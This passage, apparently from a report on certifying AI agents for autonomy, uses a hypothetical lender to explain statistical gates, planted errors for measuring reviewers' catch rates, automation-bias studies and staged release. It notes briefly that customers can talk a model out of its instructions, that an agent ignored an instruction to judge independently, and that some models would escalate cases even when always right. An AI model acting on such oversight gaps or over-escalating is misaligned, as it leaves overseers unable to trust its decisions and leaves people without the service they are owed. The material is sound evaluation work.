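where d is the share of files on which only one of the two is wrong and m is the margin. The 6.2 gives an agent that is exactly as good as the officers an 80% chance of passing, and one that is worse by the full margin a 5% chance. If d is 5%, a margin of two points requires 775 files and a margin of one point requires 3,100.

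The lender has to choose the margin itself, as it would the discount in the alternative annotator test. The margin should be much smaller for serious errors than for small differences over the size of a loan. The lender should also compare every new version of the agent with its original officers. If it compares each version only with the last one, five versions in a row could each be two points worse and still pass, leaving the agent ten points worse than the people it replaced.

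### Stopping early

If an agent makes ten errors in its first 40 cases, the lender gains little by finishing a 250-case trial. But it can't calculate the agreement rate every Friday and stop when the figure looks good, because each check is another chance for the agent to pass by luck, and stopping leaves no later cases to correct the result. Suppose the lender requires more than 98% agreement and may pass the agent after either 50 or 250 cases. An agent with a true agreement rate of 96% has a 13% chance of passing after 50 cases, which requires a perfect record, and a 2.7% chance of passing after 250.

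Medical statisticians identified this problem decades ago. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, recount how McPherson explained it in a form doctors could use. If a test is designed to give false positives 5% of the time, looking at the data ten times as they accumulate raises that rate to nearly 20%. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) found a rate of 16.5% after only five looks in a simulation with yes-or-no data. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that the rate can reach 100% if there is no limit on the number of looks.

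One remedy is to fix the number of looks beforehand and set a stricter significance threshold for each. McPherson calculated that ten looks, each at a 1.07% threshold, keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Another remedy is the sequential test developed by the statistician Abraham Wald. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) uses it to show that a test allowing several looks need not be less efficient.

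The lender could run such a test by keeping a score that starts at 1. Suppose it wants to pass agents with 99% agreement and stop those with 96% or less. After each agreement, it multiplies the score by 0.99/0.96, or about 1.03, because a good agent is slightly more likely to agree. After each disagreement, it multiplies the score by 0.01/0.04, or 0.25. The agent passes when the score reaches 20 and fails when it falls to 1/20.

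Under this rule, an agent passes after 98 agreements in a row, and each disagreement adds about 45 to the number required. It fails if it has three disagreements in the first 40 cases. An agent with 96% agreement or less has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching a score of 20, however often the lender checks. A good agent needs about 165 cases on average, while a fixed-length trial with similar error rates would need about 260. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports a similar reduction in one calculation, from an estimated 105 trials for a fixed test to 63 for a sequential one.

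"Anytime-valid" statistical tests stay valid no matter when the tester stops. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) applies them to individual decisions that AI agents make in deployment, and notes that companies already use such tests to control software releases. But a probation that stops early contains fewer unusual cases, so the lender should also set a minimum number of cases for each important group.

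### 250 cases and 190 drugs

One of Utah's pilots covers 190 drugs. If 250 renewals were spread across them at random, with each drug equally likely, the average would be 1.3 per drug and about 51 drugs would not appear. Real demand is uneven, so even more would probably be missing. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class, which would be far stronger evidence than 250 across the whole list.

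An agent can score well overall and still handle one type of case badly. Suppose 2% of the lender's applications come from farms, and the agent is wrong on half of those but on nothing else. Its overall error rate is 1%, so it has an 89% chance of passing the first gate. If the lender divides 250 cases equally among five types of loan and finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate for each type is 5.8%. To lower that limit to 1.2% for every type, the lender needs 250 error-free cases of each, or 1,250 in total.

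A separate gate for each of 190 drugs would take too long. A hospital could instead group drugs by what might go wrong, so that those requiring a recent kidney test, for example, are assessed together. This assumes that an agent that handles one drug in the group well will do the same with the others. The pooled figure can't confirm that assumption, though a doctor can judge whether it is plausible.

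Cases can also be less independent than their number suggests. If 250 applications come through ten brokers, with 25 from each, the files from one broker may share the same layout and the same mistakes. Kaur gives the usual correction, which divides the number of cases by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ measures how similar the results within a cluster are. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 250 files are worth about 74 independent ones. The upper limit after a clean run rises from 1.2% to about 4%. Kaur describes this as an approximation, but even a modest similarity clearly weakens the evidence. Running the agent five times on each file doesn't produce five independent cases either.

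Testers can find weak groups faster by choosing each new case based on earlier results. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, tried this on a language model that extracted social information from clinical notes, such as whether a patient had stable housing. Overall, the model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were.

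The test remains valid even when the auditor picks hard cases and decides when to stop, and it sometimes needed as few as 20 cases to reach a conclusion. But a search that finds no weakness clears the system only if it would have found one that existed. In simulations, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a serious weakness. The method also targeted weaknesses in groups that made up at least 5% of cases, so it could miss a problem with a rarely prescribed drug.

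### Errors too rare to wait for

If an agent makes a serious error in 1 case out of 10,000, a 250-case trial has a 97.5% chance of finding none. Kaur calculates that reducing that chance to 5% takes 29,956 cases. At 500 applications a month, the lender would need five years, and by then its supplier would probably have replaced the model several times. The alternatives take less time, but each substitutes an assumption for the missing cases.

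The lender could add difficult cases on purpose. If it gives the agent 300 applications with forged invoices and the agent catches every one, then by the rule of three the agent misses at most 1% of such forgeries. If 2 in 10,000 real applications contain forged invoices, the agent would pay out on at most 2 forged applications in every million it receives. This figure covers only one kind of serious error, and it holds only if the lender knows how common forgeries are and makes the test forgeries as convincing as real ones.

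The added cases must also distinguish good agents from bad ones. Kaur recommends testing them on a system known to have the fault. If a set of attacks exposes the fault in 90% of bad systems but raises an alarm for only 10% of acceptable ones, one clean result divides the odds that the agent is bad by nine. If the attacks raise alarms almost as often for acceptable systems as for bad ones, a clean result gives the lender little evidence about which kind it has.

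The lender can sometimes test fewer cases. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) shows that if a tester can prove that a program is safe on some of its inputs, the tester needs to sample only the rest, and the number of tests falls in proportion. Suppose the lender's payment software blocks every new loan until an officer has phoned the applicant's customers, and exempts only renewals, which make up 10% of applications. If the block prevents all serious errors on new loans, the lender needs about 3,000 clean renewals instead of 30,000 clean applications. The smaller number is not enough if somebody can switch the block off, or if a dishonest applicant can pose as a customer on the phone.

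The lender can simulate as many applications as it wants. A million would make the statistical uncertainty tiny, but they would not correct a simulator whose forgeries are too easy to detect. Kaur points out that a clean result on test cases sets no limit on errors in real use unless the two kinds of case are related. In her comparison, prompts from public safety tests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled ordinary users' questions. The lender can at least check whether the agent's error rates on common types of case are the same in simulation as in real use. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical certificates for AI agents also depend on assumptions that the audits do not test.

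Weighting errors by severity stops a hundred trivial disagreements from outweighing one disastrous loan. But an error that never occurs in the trial adds nothing to the score, whatever its weight. The lender can instead multiply the upper limit on the error rate by the cost of an error. If a serious error costs $50,000, a limit of 1.2% after 250 clean cases means an expected loss of up to $600 per case. To bring that down to $20, the cost of a review, the lender would need 7,500 clean cases.

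That calculation is deliberately pessimistic, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using upper limits in cost calculations can backfire. They prefer a Bayesian estimate, which combines the trial results with earlier knowledge. If the lender starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, its expected error rate after 250 clean cases is about 0.4%, or $200 per case. If it starts with earlier evidence equivalent to one error in 1,000 cases, the expected rate is 0.08%, or $40 per case. This fivefold difference comes entirely from the starting belief, so the lender should state that belief and explain why the earlier evidence applies to this agent.

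None of these remedies helps much with a kind of error that nobody has thought of. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance of meeting one from the number of kinds seen exactly once. If the lender's officers have logged twelve kinds of error in 1,000 files, and five occurred only once, the chance that the next file contains a new kind is about 5 in 1,000. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit on this chance that stays valid when testers decide during testing when to stop. At 5 in 1,000, the lender should expect two or three unfamiliar kinds of error in its next 500 applications, but the estimate doesn't measure how much harm they would do.

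## Keeping human approval honest

At the approval stage, officers see the agent's proposal before they decide. Every error they overlook enters the log as an agreement, so careless checking makes the agent look more accurate than it is.

Suppose the agent is wrong on 25 of the month's 500 applications, or 5%, and officers catch 40% of its errors. They overrule 10 wrong proposals and approve the other 15. If they never reject a correct proposal, the log records 490 agreements, or 98%, although the agent was right on only 95% of the applications.

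An agent can pass because officers miss its errors. The 250-case gate allows at most four disagreements. If officers caught every error, an agent that is wrong 5% of the time would have about a 0.5% chance of passing. If they catch only 40% of errors, they record disagreements in 2% of cases, and the agent's chance of passing rises to 44%. A clean record is also weaker evidence when officers miss errors. After 250 cases without a recorded error, the upper limit on the agent's error rate is 1.2% if officers catch every error, but 3% if they catch 40%.

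The share of proposals that officers reject, d, depends on three other quantities:

d = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the agent's error rate, c is the catch rate (the share of errors that officers notice) and f is the share of correct proposals that they reject. If f is zero, e = d / c, which gives 2% / 0.4 = 5% in the example. But the log contains only d, so a rejection rate of 2% could also come from an agent with a 2% error rate and officers who catch every error, or from one with a 10% error rate and officers who catch a fifth of its errors.

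Trends in the rejection rate are just as ambiguous. If the rate falls from 2% to 0.8%, the agent may have cut its error rate from 5% to 2%, or the officers may be catching 16% of its errors instead of 40%. Both can happen together. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua uses a formal model of how people work with AI to argue that better AI gives them less reason to stay attentive, so people working with a very good system can get worse results than people working with a mediocre one.

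### Planted errors

The lender can measure the catch rate by taking files whose right answer is known, attaching a wrong proposal to each and mixing them into the officers' queue. For example, a proposal might be to approve a bakery's loan because of its orders from a hotel, when the hotel contract ended last month. If officers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 40%, and the lender can divide the 2% in its log by 0.4 to estimate that 5% of proposals are wrong. The software must ensure that no money or letter goes out if an officer approves a planted proposal.

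Fifty planted errors give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 28% to 54%, so the agent's error rate could be between about 4% and 7%, before allowing for chance variation in the 2%. With 200 planted errors and the same catch rate, the range would narrow to between 4.3% and 6%.

A bigger danger is planting errors that are too easy to catch. Suppose half of the agent's mistakes are faulty sums, which officers catch 70% of the time, and half are misjudged contracts, which they catch 10% of the time, for an overall catch rate of 40%. If the lender plants only faulty sums, it will measure a 70% catch rate and conclude that the agent is wrong in 2.9% of cases instead of the true 5%. The lender should plant several kinds of error, including some of the serious ones it fears most, and report a catch rate for each kind.

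The lender should also plant some proposals that it knows are right. If officers reject 1% of correct proposals, the log in the example will show 2.95% disagreement, and dividing by 0.4 gives 7.4%, which is too high. The full correction is

e = (d − f) / (c − f) = (2.95% − 1%) / (40% − 1%) = 5%.

Officers should know that the lender plants errors, though not which files contain them. Knowing this may make them more careful, which is good for customers, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the lender keeps planting errors. A lender that plants errors for one month and relies on the result for a year is probably overestimating how many errors its officers catch.

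Weber and Taneja, who proposed the separate ladder of autonomy for each skill, note that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking. They propose monitoring reviewers' engagement and recommend periodic "seeded checks", or planted errors. They did not test these proposals. They did not measure reviewers' attention in their pilot, and their formula for promoting an agent does not include engagement.

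Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people supervise Claude Code, its programming agent, which can ask permission before it runs a command. In the test, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. If reviewers caught 13.6% of errors, an agent that is wrong 5% of the time would appear to be right 99.3% of the time.

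The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than people protecting real projects. Anthropic also used the result to promote a product, an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The exact rate may not apply to loan officers, but the test shows how to measure theirs. The decline over a session is also less certain than it looks, because testers who reached 50 requests may have worked differently from the start.

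### Experiments with faulty advice

Physicians who have learned about the weaknesses of language models still follow bad advice from them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

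The physicians with faulty advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases. The others scored 84.9% and were right in 90.5% of cases. These averages include three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the errors elsewhere did not worsen diagnoses in those three cases, the faulty advice lowered the accuracy of the leading diagnosis by about 29 percentage points in the cases where it was given. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT's advice.

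*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 paper by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Twelve of the next 40 suggestions were wrong.

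| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that the system was simulated and that the figures don't carry over directly to practice. The simulated system's suggestions were wrong 30% of the time in the main set. Users might soon stop trusting a real system that failed so often, but they might be even less watchful if it rarely failed.

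People also give up correct answers they have already written down. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician abandoned the right answer.

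The sources seem to have mattered a great deal. Physicians kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 decisions when they thought at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. The citations may not have caused all of this difference, because the physicians judged the sources themselves, and someone already inclined to trust an answer may read its sources generously.

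Some experiments report much less automation bias, partly because of how they count it. In a randomised trial of an AI system for examining lung tissue, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that users harmfully adopted wrong advice in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the system was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the rate of harmful adoption when it was wrong was 10%. That is still far better than the radiologists' result in 2023.

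In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether samples were above or below a 25% threshold, before and after seeing an AI system's figure. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, which corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one 38 times. The paper reports those 38 as a rate of 7%, but this is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so the experts must have accepted a larger share of the wrong advice.

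The share of an agent's mistakes that reviewers catch depends on who the reviewers are, how they work and how plausible the mistakes are. It varies too widely for a lender to use a rate measured in another profession.

### Loan officers

A field experiment in lending found that people can usefully correct an algorithm if they choose the right cases. Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes it in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Loan evaluators worked with a highly accurate algorithm, and some could see the main factors behind each recommendation. These evaluators did not disagree with the algorithm much more often than the others, but their disagreements improved more decisions. They wrongly rejected fewer qualified applicants without approving many more risky ones. Results got worse when evaluators overrode the algorithm too often.

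Lu's explanation is that the evaluators noticed when the algorithm's reasons contradicted one another. This may be why seeing reasons helped them, while Chanda's dermatologists made more mistakes when the citations seemed sound. Suppose the agent proposes a loan to the bakery because "the hotel provides steady income", but its summary also says that the hotel has cancelled its contract. An officer who reads both will probably stop. But if the agent has overlooked the cancellation, its explanation will be consistent and persuasive, and the officer will find the error only by opening the file. A lender that plants errors should include both those that make the explanation contradict itself and those that only the file reveals.

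Lu doesn't say in the interview what share of the algorithm's errors the evaluators caught, so his experiment can't supply the catch rate the correction needs. *The Value of Man in AI Man* measures the human contribution differently, at a company that lends to small businesses. An AI model recommends whether to approve each loan and on what terms, and a loan officer interviews the borrower online before making the final decision. For loans approved in 2024, the researchers compare the profit from the officers' decisions with the profit the company would have made by following the model. This comparison shows whether officers are worth their cost on average, but not how many wrong approvals they let through.

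### Approval without review

People in these experiments at least looked at the cases. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had signed denials in batches. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments that Cigna would pay for and listed the mismatches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, and said that the process sped up payment for routine procedures and took place after patients had received care.

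The software followed simple rules and was not an AI agent, but the case shows that a signature can prove little. A doctor who approves a whole list at once agrees with every item, right or wrong.

Patients in California filed a proposed class action against Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. The judge ruled on whether the patients had alleged enough to continue, not on whether Cigna had broken the law. Since January 2025, California law has required a licensed clinician to make an insurer's decisions about medical necessity. But a licensed doctor can still spend only 1.2 seconds on a claim, so such a law protects patients only if somebody checks how the clinician decides.

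Users of programming agents also approve more actions automatically as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its agents. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code carry out every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users.

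Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and the switch may be sensible if users have good reason to trust the agent and its mistakes are easy to undo. But we can't tell from the usage figures whether users intervened in the right places. People also supervised complex work less. In products that other companies built on the service, 87% of the agent's actions on simple tasks had some human oversight, compared with 67% on complex ones.

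Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of requests to run a single command but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But people may think harder about a few substantial choices than about hundreds of small ones. So the lender could ask an officer to approve the bakery's loan as a whole, with the evidence attached, rather than every document request and calculation.

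### Comparing the countermeasures

The lender has several ways to make approvals more reliable. The costs below assume, as before, that reviewing a file costs $20.

| Countermeasure | Cost to the lender | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officers decide before they see the proposal | A full decision on each file instead of a quick check | Officers may still abandon a right answer afterwards |
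| A second officer judges a sample without seeing earlier answers | $1,000 a month for 50 files | A small sample contains few errors |
| Planted errors | $1,000 a month for 50 files, plus the work of preparing them | They cover only errors that somebody thought of |
| Accuracy warnings beside each proposal | Running several other models on each file | Models may share the same mistake |
| Limits on workload | More officers or slower decisions | Time to read a file doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it |
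| Reviewers whom the vendor does not pay | Fees, and time to learn the lender's rules | Independent reviewers can be inattentive too |

The evidence that physicians make better decisions if they answer before seeing an AI's answer is mixed. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 US physicians either to see an AI system's diagnosis from the start or to give their own answer before seeing it. Those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 points. Answering first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half excluding six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

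This trial provides little evidence about protection from bad advice, because the AI's answers were generally good and the researchers planted no errors in them. People who follow advice closely will score well when it is usually right.

For a probation, the main benefit of deciding first is that it records the officer's judgement before the agent can influence it. The lender can calculate the agreement rate from these records even if the officer later gives in to the agent. The lender could ask officers to decide first on a random 100 of the month's 500 files, which would in effect continue the silent trial on a small scale. Suppose agreement is 85% on those files and 98% on the rest. Some of that gap may be errors that officers missed, and some may be ambiguous files where an officer reasonably accepted a proposal that differed from their own first choice. A third party has to read the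 disagreements to tell them apart.

As in a silent trial, the agent must not see the officer's answer before recording its own. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI system along with the case. The system was told to analyse the case independently before considering their answers but, judging by the transcripts, it didn't always do so. Telling the agent to ignore the officer's answer may therefore not be enough.

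A second reader finds real errors, including kinds that nobody thought to plant, but these errors are rare. In the opening example, 15 of the 490 approved proposals were wrong, so a random 50 would contain 1.5 errors on average and have about a 19% chance of containing none. A second reader is therefore a slow way to measure the catch rate, but she is useful for checking whether the lender is planting the right kinds of errors. If most of the real errors she finds are of a kind the lender has never planted, the lender should start planting that kind. She should see neither the agent's proposal nor the first officer's approval, so that she can't defer to either.

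A simple warning beside the proposal can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. Three of its recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

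The result is promising, but half of the recommendations were faulty, far more than an agent should produce by the time it reaches the approval stage. If only 1 proposal in 20 is wrong, officers may learn to trust a green light as readily as they trusted the agent. The lights will also fail when all the models misread a file in the same way. The lender should separately measure how often officers catch planted errors that get a green light.

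Some indirect evidence supports limits on workload. The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test suggests that long runs of approvals are dangerous. For the pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, but it made the resulting errors larger. These findings don't establish how many files an officer can safely review in a day, but a lender can find out by planting errors at different points in the day and setting the limit where the catch rate begins to fall.

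In the meantime, short review times are a useful warning sign. Reviewing 500 applications a month at 10 minutes each takes about 83 hours. If the log shows that officers spend 40 seconds on most of them, they are not reading the bank statements. Requiring a minimum time would not solve this, because an officer can leave a file open while doing something else.

The case for independent reviewers rests more on incentives than on experiments. Suppose the vendor pays a reviewer to judge the agent's proposals in the 250-case gate, and she has already disagreed with four. If she rejects one more, the agent fails and the vendor loses months of sales. Even if she is honest, she has a reason to side with the agent on a doubtful file. For the same reason, it matters who employed the physicians in Utah's prescribing pilots.

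The vendor can still pay for the review, provided that the lender or a regulator chooses the reviewers and gives them the same fee whatever they decide. Reviewing 250 files costs $5,000, far less than the $200,000 cost of passing a poor agent in the earlier example. Reviewers should not see the running count of disagreements, and the vendor should not choose the planted errors, because it would benefit from easy ones.

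The lender's own officers are independent of the vendor, but they still have a stake in the result. A manager who has promised savings may press them to approve quickly, while officers who expect the agent to replace them may reject too much. Planted proposals, some correct and some wrong, reveal both problems by showing how often officers approve wrong ones and reject correct ones.

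## Releasing cases in stages and taking them back

Once the agent has passed an approval stage with honest reviewers, the lender can let it decide some applications alone. The lender can start with cases where an error is unlikely and would cost little, and leave the rest of the 500 monthly applications with officers.

### Choosing the first cases

PagerDuty's *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026) describes how a software company is preparing to let agents change its code without human review. The company sorts every change into one of ten kinds of work, such as documentation or new features, and one of five levels of impact, based on how far the change reaches and how hard it would be to undo. Each of the 50 resulting groups has its own record. A group becomes eligible for release once PagerDuty has seen enough examples and reviewers have approved a high enough share without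 asking for revisions. People still handle any work the policy doesn't cover. The system isn't making decisions yet, so there are no results.

The lender could sort loans in the same way. Small renewals of existing credit lines are a good first group, because they are frequent and each mistake loses little money. A kind of loan that makes up 2% of applications produces only ten cases a month, so evidence about it builds up slowly and releasing it saves little.

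Within the released groups, an exclusion list names cases the agent may never decide, such as loans to a business in a legal dispute. Utah's prescribing pilots similarly combine a list of permitted drugs with hard stops, which are rules that force escalation when a particular fact appears, however confident the agent is. For the lender, a bank account that changed last week could trigger a hard stop. For a patient on apixaban, any mention of black stools could trigger one. The payment or prescribing software should enforce these rules, because a language model can miss an instruction or a customer can persuade it to ignore one.

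The software also needs a reliable source for the facts. If the agent determines whether an application is a renewal, it can mistake a first-time loan for one and decide a case the rules bar it from deciding. The lender should take that fact from its own account records. PagerDuty classifies each change twice, first from the plan and then from the finished code.

A value limit caps the damage from a single error. But a fraudster facing a limit of $10,000 can send 25 applications for $10,000 instead of one for $250,000. The lender therefore also needs separate limits on the total the agent can pay to one owner, through one broker, and in one day. If the daily limit is $100,000 and officers read each day's files before the next day's payments go out, a trick that works on every file costs the lender at most $100,000, provided the officers recognise it.

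### How confident is confident enough

The lender can divide the remaining cases by the agent's confidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give the basic rule. If a wrong decision costs c_w and escalating a case costs c_l, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below

1 − c_l / c_w.

Suppose a serious error on a loan of up to $10,000 costs the lender $4,000 on average, and a review costs $20 and catches every such error. The agent should escalate any case with more than a 0.5% chance of a serious error. If a serious error costs $50,000, as in earlier examples, the threshold falls to 0.04%. If officers catch only 40% of serious errors, the threshold for the smaller loans rises from 0.5% to 1.25%, though the lender would usually do better to improve the review than to release riskier cases.

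The agent's stated confidence is a poor guide to these probabilities. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight language models to predict recorded human decisions, including whether a lender had approved a loan, and then to act on the prediction or escalate. The models' estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, but their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. The models also differed in the accuracy threshold at which they became more likely to act than escalate. It ranged from 53% to over 100%, so some would usually escalate even if they were always right, and it differed by 25 points between two models from the same family.

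Instructions can help an agent choose between acting and escalating. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 87% of the time, up from 65%, when the researchers told it that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating and gave it more room to reason. But they also gave the models in this test a figure for how accurate a prediction was likely to be, which a lender's agent would not normally have.

The lender should therefore use the confidence score only to rank cases, and should itself measure the error rate at each score level. The score could come from the agent, from how often repeated runs agree, or from a separate model that checks the decision.

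### Three methods and their guarantees

Statisticians have developed several ways to decide which cases a machine should keep.

| Method | How it works | Guarantee | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selective prediction | Releases cases whose score is above a threshold | With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the error rate among released cases is below the limit | Test cases and future cases are independent draws from the same population |
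| Learning to defer | Trains a model to choose between machine and person for each case | None without strong assumptions | The trained model must also choose well on new cases |
| Conformal risk control | Picks the least strict threshold that keeps a measure of loss below the limit | The expected loss on the next case is below the limit | The next case is interchangeable with the test cases, and a stricter threshold never increases the loss |

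In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) tested selective prediction on software that sorts photographs into ten categories. They set an error limit of 1%, to be met with 99.9% probability. The method accepted about 79% of new photographs and misclassified 0.92% of those it accepted. The guarantee holds even if the confidence score is bad, but a bad score leaves few cases above the threshold. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that such a limit becomes too optimistic when the test data include several runs of an agent on the same task.

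Learning to defer can account for the officers' weaknesses as well as the agent's. For example, it might learn to send seasonal businesses to the agent because officers misjudge them. But Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, point out that its reliability depends on how well the trained model predicts, which makes firm guarantees difficult. A lender that uses this method should still test the cases it would release, as it would with any other way of choosing them.

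Conformal risk control (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a weaker guarantee than selective prediction because it limits only the average loss across trials. Some trials will produce a threshold that is too lenient, and others will produce one that is too strict. The method also requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. The share of all applications that are both released and seriously wrong meets this condition, but the error rate among released applications does not, because it can rise if a stricter threshold removes mostly correct decisions and leaves the errors behind.

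When a loss can both rise and fall as the threshold increases, the original conformal risk control method can fail badly. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a correction based on how much the chosen threshold shifts when one case is left out. In a test on photographs with a target of 90% accuracy, the correction was only 0.6 percentage points, and the uncorrected method fell just short of the target.

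All the guarantees in the table depend on the assumption that future cases will resemble past ones. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that this may not be true in practice. In lending, a recession or a new kind of fraud is enough to make that assumption false.

### A silent trial of 5,000 cases

Suppose the lender and its sister companies run the agent silently on 5,000 applications for loans of up to $10,000, and a third party judges every decision. The lender sorts the decisions by confidence into three bands, which it fixed before the trial. It will release a band only if the 95% upper limit on the band's serious error rate is below 0.5%.

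| Band | Cases | Serious errors | Error rate | Upper limit | Review cost saved by release | Cost of the errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most confident 60% | 3,000 | 6 | 0.2% | 0.39% | $60,000 | $24,000 |
| Next 25% | 1,250 | 13 | 1.0% | 1.6% | $25,000 | $52,000 |
| Last 15% | 750 | 45 | 6.0% | 7.6% | $15,000 | $180,000 |

The lender should release the first band and keep the others with officers. Even if the first band's true error rate were 0.39%, its errors would cost about $47,000, which is less than the cost of the review.

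Each band should pass by itself. The first two bands together contain 19 serious errors in 4,250 cases, or 0.45%, which looks acceptable, but the upper confidence limit of 0.66% is too high. Even if it were low enough, pooling would be misleading because the accurate first band would hide a second band that costs more to release than to review.

The result also depends on when the lender chose the bands. If it had searched the 5,000 results for the lowest threshold that passed, it could have found one that passed by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method corrects for this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of thresholds tried, here 13. The upper limit for the first band then rises from 0.39% to 0.53%, and the band fails. If the lender had named three possible thresholds in advance, the corrected limit would be 0.46%, and the band would pass.

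What the 0.5% is a percentage of matters even more. Conformal risk control could limit the share of all 5,000 applications that are both released and seriously wrong. Its formula adds one to both the errors and the cases, so releasing the first two bands gives (19 + 1) / 5,001, or 0.40%, which is well within the limit. Escalated cases lower this figure because they count as harmless. A supplier could truthfully advertise either percentage, so the lender should ask what the errors were divided by.

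Judging 5,000 decisions at $20 each costs $100,000. Releasing the first band saves $12 per application received and loses $4.80 in errors, so the group needs about 14,000 more applications to recover the cost of the trial. A small lender that works alone may never recover it.

### When to show people the agent's answer

The lender could send the second band to officers with or without the agent's proposal. It could also keep officers in charge of the first band and show them the proposal. Whether this works better than automation depends on what officers do with the proposal.

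Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured this in an online experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, latest version August 2026). In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 factual statements were true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. For every statement, they saw a probability that it was true, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so that about 70% of the statements given a probability of 0.7 were true.

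The study estimates a function, V(x), which is the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see the probability x. If the AI system decides alone, it calls a statement true when x is above 0.5, and it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Automation is therefore better when

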